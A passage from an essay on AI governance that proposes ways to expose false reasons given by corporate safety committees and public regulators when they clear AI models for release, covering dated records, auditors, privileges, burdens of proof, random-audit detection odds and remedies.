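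For public bodies, the overseer could also be attached to Congress. Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", and Just Security's *Should Inspectors General Be Moved to the Legislative Branch* discusses doing that with inspectors general. An AI inspectorate of this kind could investigate regulators and publish its findings. It probably couldn't give orders, since the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

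Some people oppose giving overseers this protection. Eric Soskin of the Transportation Department, one of the 17 dismissed inspectors general, took the government's side in court and argued in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025) that removal at will is the "overwhelming default rule". Roberts's point about accountability also has some force for companies, because a committee member nobody can remove might block releases out of stubbornness or do no work. Listing those failings as causes for removal would solve most of this problem, although a company could then use one of them as a pretext.

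### A record from the day of the decision

The hypothetical safety committee that cleared a model eight days before launch could make its reasons testable by sending its full statement to an outside auditor on the day it votes, before the model's release. The auditor would keep a dated copy that the company couldn't change. If the committee later gave a different explanation, anyone with access to both could compare them.

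The record must also include material the committee did not write for the auditor, such as test logs, the testers' recommendation, the launch schedule and messages to committee members about the model. The committee should not choose which messages to keep. The government's first record in the humanities grants case left out ChatGPT, and Ilya Sutskever sent his memo about Altman as a disappearing email. It would be safer to keep messages automatically, perhaps for the five years that SB 53 sets for redacted documents.

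People who know that a system is saving their messages may make phone calls instead. A charter can require members to note any conversation in which somebody raises a contract or a launch date. It can't make them comply, but if they don't, a colleague who was on the call has a specific breach to report.

Courts need to enforce public bodies' duty to keep records, because the officials who would destroy records often outrank the archivists. In spring 2026 the Justice Department took the position that the Presidential Records Act, which makes White House records public property, is unconstitutional. The judge in *American Historical Association v. Trump* responded with an injunction that made most White House employees keep their records from 26 May but did not cover Trump or Vice President JD Vance, CBS News reported. White House records matter for AI oversight because the White House negotiated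 its September accord with developers directly, so a good part of the federal record may be there and not at a regulator.

### Someone who can complain

Federal courts hear cases only from people with standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court could remedy. Hardly anyone has standing when a committee wrongly clears a model. Legislators usually can't sue instead, because the Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that individual members of Congress generally can't sue over a loss of institutional power. Grassley and Durbin could write a letter and hold hearings, but they probably could not have brought the inspectors general's case.

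A state attorney general is the best public enforcer for a company's committee. Attorneys general can sue under their own state's laws without having been harmed themselves, and those of California and Delaware already supervise OpenAI's nonprofit. But they have many other duties, so a charter should give the outside auditor, and any committee member who voted against a decision, a right to demand a review without first going to court.

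If an outside auditor itself gives false reasons, it is up to the developer that hired it to sue for breach of contract. But the developer may have wanted a favourable report, so the attorney general or a professional licensing body would be a better enforcer.

Courts can already review a public regulator's action against a developer. When a regulator decides not to act, the natural enforcers of the duty are legislative committees and inspectors general. For instance, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, whose inspector general can ask why the Center did not object to a model. But Trump could remove the inspector general for asking, as long as he gave Congress some reason.

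### Internal messages and the privileges that protect them

Privileges let people withhold certain evidence even from a court. Two of them would cause the most trouble here.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of getting legal advice. A company could try to exploit it by copying a lawyer into every discussion of a launch. That shouldn't work, since the Supreme Court said in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege covers communications and not the underlying facts. But in practice somebody has to go through the messages one by one and argue over which are privileged. Companies also have a legitimate reason not to show legal advice to an auditor, because they might then lose the right to withhold it from anyone who sues them.

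A charter could avoid much of this by having lawyers give their advice in a separate file that the auditor doesn't see. The auditor could see everything else that reaches the committee, including a message in which the chief executive discusses a contract and copies in a lawyer. The auditor would still miss a reason that appeared only in legal advice, such as a fear that delaying the launch would breach a contract, so the committee would have to disclose that reason itself.

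The deliberative process privilege lets the government withhold drafts and recommendations written before a decision, so that officials can speak frankly. It is weaker than attorney-client privilege. In a 1998 dispute over documents subpoenaed from bank regulators, the D.C. Circuit held that the government can't use the privilege when a lawsuit is about the government's intent. It's less clear whether that exception covers an ordinary claim that an agency gave a contrived reason. A judge can read the disputed documents privately before deciding whether the privilege applies, which makes courts the best enforcers of the duty when the evidence is in regulators' records.

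Another obstacle is that reviewers don't know what to ask for, and whistleblowers can tell them. The census plaintiffs knew to look for more documents only after Wilbur Ross added his second memo. A tester who heard the chief executive mention a contract can tell an auditor when the meeting took place and who was there.

### What a random audit would catch

An auditor can't investigate every decision in depth. Suppose a body makes 40 decisions a year and gives a pretext for 2 of them. The auditor picks 10 at random and reads them closely.

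The auditor misses both pretexts only if both are among the 30 decisions left unread. The first is among them with probability 30/40, and if it is, the second is too with probability 29/39. The chance of drawing at least one pretext is therefore 1 − (30 × 29)/(40 × 39), or about 44%.

The auditor also has to recognise a pretext on reading it. If that happens half the time, the overall chance of catching at least one is about 24%. The auditor has about a 38% chance of drawing exactly one pretext, with a 50% chance of then catching it, and about a 6% chance of drawing both, with a 75% chance of then catching at least one.

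| What the auditor does | Chance of catching at least one pretext |
|---|---|
| Reads 10 decisions at random | 24% |
| Reads 20 at random | 44% |
| Reads all 40 | 75% |
| Reads 10 at random but recognises every pretext | 44% |
| Reads 10 suspicious decisions that include both pretexts | 75% |
| Reads 10 suspicious decisions that include one pretext | 50% |
| Reads 10 at random, and insiders may report what they know | 63% |

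The last row assumes that an insider has a 30% chance of reporting each pretext, independently of the audit, and always brings enough evidence to prove it. The assumption about evidence is optimistic. Under these assumptions, insider reports alone would expose at least one pretext 51% of the time, about twice as often as the random audit.

Reading twice as many decisions helps about as much as recognising every pretext, and it probably costs more. Choosing the right 10 is better than either. A charter could list features that put a decision in the auditor's pile automatically:

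- The body overruled its own testers or skipped a step in its procedure.
- It decided within two weeks of a planned launch.
- It changed its explanation afterwards.
- Somebody inside reported a hidden reason.

These resemble the signs of pretext that courts look for in employment cases. A committee can avoid a published list, for example by deciding 15 days before a launch, so the auditor should also keep a few random picks. If a body kept up the same habits, the chance that those picks would expose it would rise from 24% in one year to about 55% over three, though the dangerous release could come in the first year.

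Auditors will also suspect some honest decisions. A random sample of 10 decisions a year would contain, on average, 9.5 honest decisions and 0.5 pretexts. If auditors wrongly suspect 5% of the honest ones, they will raise about 0.48 false alarms and 0.25 true alarms a year, so roughly two in three suspicions will be mistaken. A suspicion from an audit should therefore lead only to a deeper inquiry, with access to messages and interviews.

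Courts require a strong showing of bad faith before they look outside an agency's record. That makes some sense for a regulator facing a hostile developer. For a company's committee, something like Delaware's "credible basis" standard would be enough, because the auditor works in confidence and has no reason to delay a launch just to cause trouble.

### Who has to prove what

Once an inquiry begins, the auditor should have to show that a consideration missing from the stated reasons reached the people who decided, and that they had some reason to care about it. The body would then have to prove that the consideration played no part in the decision. This rule is harsher than the one most American employers face but similar to the one in whistleblower cases. It is reasonable to put this burden on the body because it controls the evidence and could have mentioned the consideration when it gave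 its reasons.

Suppose the auditor finds the chief executive's message about the contract, and the committee replies that it would have cleared the model anyway. The committee had a duty to give its real reasons, so it broke that duty by leaving out the contract, even if it would have made the same decision without it. This same-decision defence should affect only the remedy, as it does under Title VII.

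Public regulators should keep the presumption that they acted properly. If one stray email could shift the burden of proof, developers would shift it in every case, and regulators have fewer lawyers than developers do. The presumption should not apply when somebody dismisses an overseer. If a company removes a committee member within six months of a vote against a launch, the company should have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the vote was not the reason.

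### What should follow from a false reason

The easiest remedy is publication. An auditor could publish a finding that a committee hid a commercial reason without revealing any technical secrets. The finding would matter most to people who can act on it, such as investors, large customers and attorneys general. The inspectors general's case is a warning against relying on publication, because it was public knowledge within days that Trump had given Congress no reasons for firing them. Lawfare (2025) predicted that their independence would depend less on legal protections than on whether Congress stood up for them, and doubted that Congress would.

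A penalty has to be large to deter pretexts if few are detected. In the random audit above, each pretext has a one-in-four chance of being sampled and, if sampled, a one-in-two chance of being recognized, so only one in eight is caught. If a false reason saves a contract worth $20 million to the company, the fine would need to exceed $160 million to deter it. California's maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, an expected fine of only $125,000. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover could be large enough. For a developer with $10 billion in sales, the fine could reach $300 million if the Commission treated a false account of a release as a breach of the AI Act.

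Personal liability would get members' attention more easily, but it could also drive good people off committees and leave the writing to lawyers. Many people are also sincerely wrong about their own motives, as the experiments on choices show. Members should therefore be liable only for statements of fact they know are false, such as a signed declaration that nobody mentioned a launch date. An attorney general, rather than the auditor, should bring these cases, because people would soon stop talking to an auditor that could ruin committee members financially.

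The usual remedy against a regulator is for a court to send the decision back for fresh reasons. This suits a company's committee less well, since the same five people would probably write a more convincing pretext. Under the charter, the decision could instead go to members who did not vote the first time, along with the original statement and the auditor's finding.

The strongest remedy is to cancel the decision, as courts can do with a regulator's order. For a company, an automatic rule would be quicker. A clearance would count only once the auditor had received the full reasons, and it would lapse if an inquiry found them false. The engineers would then have no authority to release the model, or to keep it on sale, until the committee decided again. Cancelling a clearance is easy before a launch but disruptive afterwards, when hospitals or businesses may depend on the model, so the reviewer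 should be able to give customers a few weeks to switch. Cancelling can't withdraw a model whose weights the company has already published, because people will have made copies.
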